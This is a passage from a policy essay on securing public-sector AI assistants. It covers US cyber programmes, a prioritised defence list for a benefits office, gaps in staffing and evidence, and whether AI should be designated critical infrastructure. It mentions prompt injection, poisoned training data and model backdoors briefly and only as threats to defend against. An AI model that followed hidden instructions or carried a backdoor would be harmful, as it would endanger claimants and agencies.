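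The US programmes depend more on AI companies. Around the start of June 2026, President Trump ordered the Homeland Security Secretary to help state and local governments and critical infrastructure operators get cybersecurity tools. By then, Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to its Mythos model, had found more than 10,000 serious flaws (Jenkins, 2026). Anthropic was also preparing a public-sector programme using its generally available models, and OpenAI had offered defenders of critical infrastructure a limited preview of a cybersecurity model (Jenkins, 2026).

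States gain from these schemes even if they never use the tools, because they can install the fixes that software companies release. But nobody else is likely to check the custom program that a state wrote twenty years ago to calculate benefits. To check it, the state needs its own access to the tools and staff to deal with the flaws the tools find.

### Where a small office should start

Official advice is to put basic security first. According to techUK's summary, the NCSC's view is that the core principles of cybersecurity have not changed. Most of the measures in CISA's November alert are familiar, such as stronger logins and faster patching.

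This claim can be tested with the earlier risk estimate for the benefits office. If basic security halved serious intrusions, the yearly chance of harm through the assistant would fall only from 10.9% to 10.6%. But the expected loss would fall from £35,200 to £22,700, because intrusions are the costliest events. Basic security would also protect the case files and the payment system, which the estimate leaves out. For both reasons, it deserves most of the money.

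Even an office with perfect passwords and fully patched software would be open to poisoned public data and prompt injection. The Atlantic Council's *Securing AI Data Supply Chain* (2025) has a better rule than relying on these basics alone: apply existing security practices to AI data where they fit, and add separate measures for risks that ordinary IT security doesn't cover.

Some of those separate measures cost almost nothing if the office takes them at the design stage. With few specialists, it could work in this order:

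1. Limit what the assistant can read, change and send. Managers can decide this before the purchase, and it reduces the damage from a hidden instruction, a backdoor or a stolen account.
2. Secure logins and anything that faces the internet. The office should require phishing-resistant authentication, close services it doesn't need and copy the directive's rule of fixing the most dangerous flaws within three days.
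3. Keep a protected copy of the case files and enough trained people to work by hand. This helps whatever the cause of the failure.
4. Use retrieval from a controlled store instead of fine-tuning, which removes the need to protect and check a training set.
5. Put incident reporting, notice of model changes and a list of components in the contract. This takes a lawyer's time more than a specialist's.
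6. Test new models and packages in isolation, and pin the versions that pass.
7. Leave the search for backdoors to suppliers and national bodies, since even specialists can't do it reliably for large models.

The first two steps could be swapped. An office whose assistant can read only one file and write only drafts should go straight to securing its logins, because the assistant is already limited. If the assistant can change thousands of bank accounts, the office should restrict it immediately, even if patching is late.

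### Capacity and evidence

Many agencies would struggle to do everything on that list. In a survey by Deloitte and the association of US state technology chiefs, only 22% of state security chiefs felt confident that they could protect public data, down from 48% in 2022. Just 26% were confident that state data was safe from threats that start in local government or public universities, down from 59%. Jenkins reports that security budgets are mostly flat or falling. Confidence may have fallen partly because security chiefs now understand the threat better, rather than because security has worsened. But they know their own staffing, and Utah's technology chief said his state was "under-resourced".

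CISA, which many US states rely on for advice and testing, lost about a third of its staff in 2025. In Britain, old systems make up around 28% of the government's technology, according to its January 2026 action plan, and some no longer get security updates.

An agency short of staff will usually buy more from suppliers, who are a source of vulnerability according to the same survey. It may then have nobody who can judge whether a supplier's bill of materials is complete or its test results are meaningful. AI tools may relieve some of the shortage. Security chiefs in 23 states said they used generative AI for defence, and those in 21 more planned to within a year. These tools also need accounts, permissions and people to check their findings.

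There is very little evidence on whether the guidance reduces incidents. The documents rely mostly on expert judgement and sometimes give little detail about real attacks. The allied supply-chain guidance says that joint reporting on AI data security "confirmed" that adversaries are already poisoning training data. However, the 2025 sheet's evidence on poisoning through the web comes from researchers' demonstrations of what an attacker could do.

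National statistics don't show whether basic defences prevent incidents either. Certifications under Cyber Essentials, Britain's scheme for basic security, rose by almost 20% in the year that nationally significant incidents fell by 61%. But far too few organisations are certified for this to explain the fall, and those that apply are probably more careful anyway.

A ministry could run a randomised trial by choosing at random which 50 of its 100 benefits offices adopt a measure first. Real incidents would be too rare to show whether the measure worked. At one serious intrusion per office every 20 years, 50 offices would average 2.5 a year, and halving the rate would cut that to 1.25, a difference that chance could easily produce. The ministry could instead plant 100 manipulated drafts in each office and compare how many of the 5,000 in each group the caseworkers catch. It could also compare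 how quickly the two groups detect test intrusions. This wouldn't prove that the measure reduced real losses, but it would be better evidence than any in the current guidance.

### Designating AI as critical infrastructure

ARI bases its case for designating AI on four tests that CISA proposed in 2021. The sector must provide common functions, its disruption must be debilitating, existing arrangements must fail to manage its risks, and it must benefit from the coordination that designation brings. Designation would let the government name a lead agency for AI, decide which companies belong to the sector and set up ways for them to share warnings.

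The argument is most convincing for shared models, because no single agency currently has the job of tracing and warning every organisation that uses a flawed one. A company that finds the flaw may also hesitate to tell its competitors unless there is an established channel for doing so.

The first test is harder to pass. ARI's sector includes model developers, data centres, chip factories and the platforms that deliver AI services. A chip factory and a chatbot company face very different threats, and many of these firms already belong to the information technology or communications sectors. Overlapping rules are a practical problem. Microsoft has asked for an exemption in the British Bill because a cloud company that runs its own data centres could face two sets of duties for the same operation.

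A designation also wouldn't by itself impose security standards on AI companies, which is why ARI separately asks Congress to let the executive branch set them. It wouldn't give a state benefits office more staff either. If CISA were the lead agency, it would take on a new sector after losing a third of its people.

Whether losing AI would be debilitating depends partly on how public agencies use it. The loss could be a serious nuisance for an office that can go back to manual work for a month, but if the office has kept only the 71 caseworkers it needs to check drafts, most claimants would be left waiting. Governments could therefore protect the services themselves by requiring any office that pays benefits to show that it can keep paying them without AI. That would work even if the President never designates the sector, but if 100 offices shared a compromised model, they would still need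 to be warned. Somebody would have to keep a list of which offices use which model, and a sector's lead agency would be a reasonable choice.
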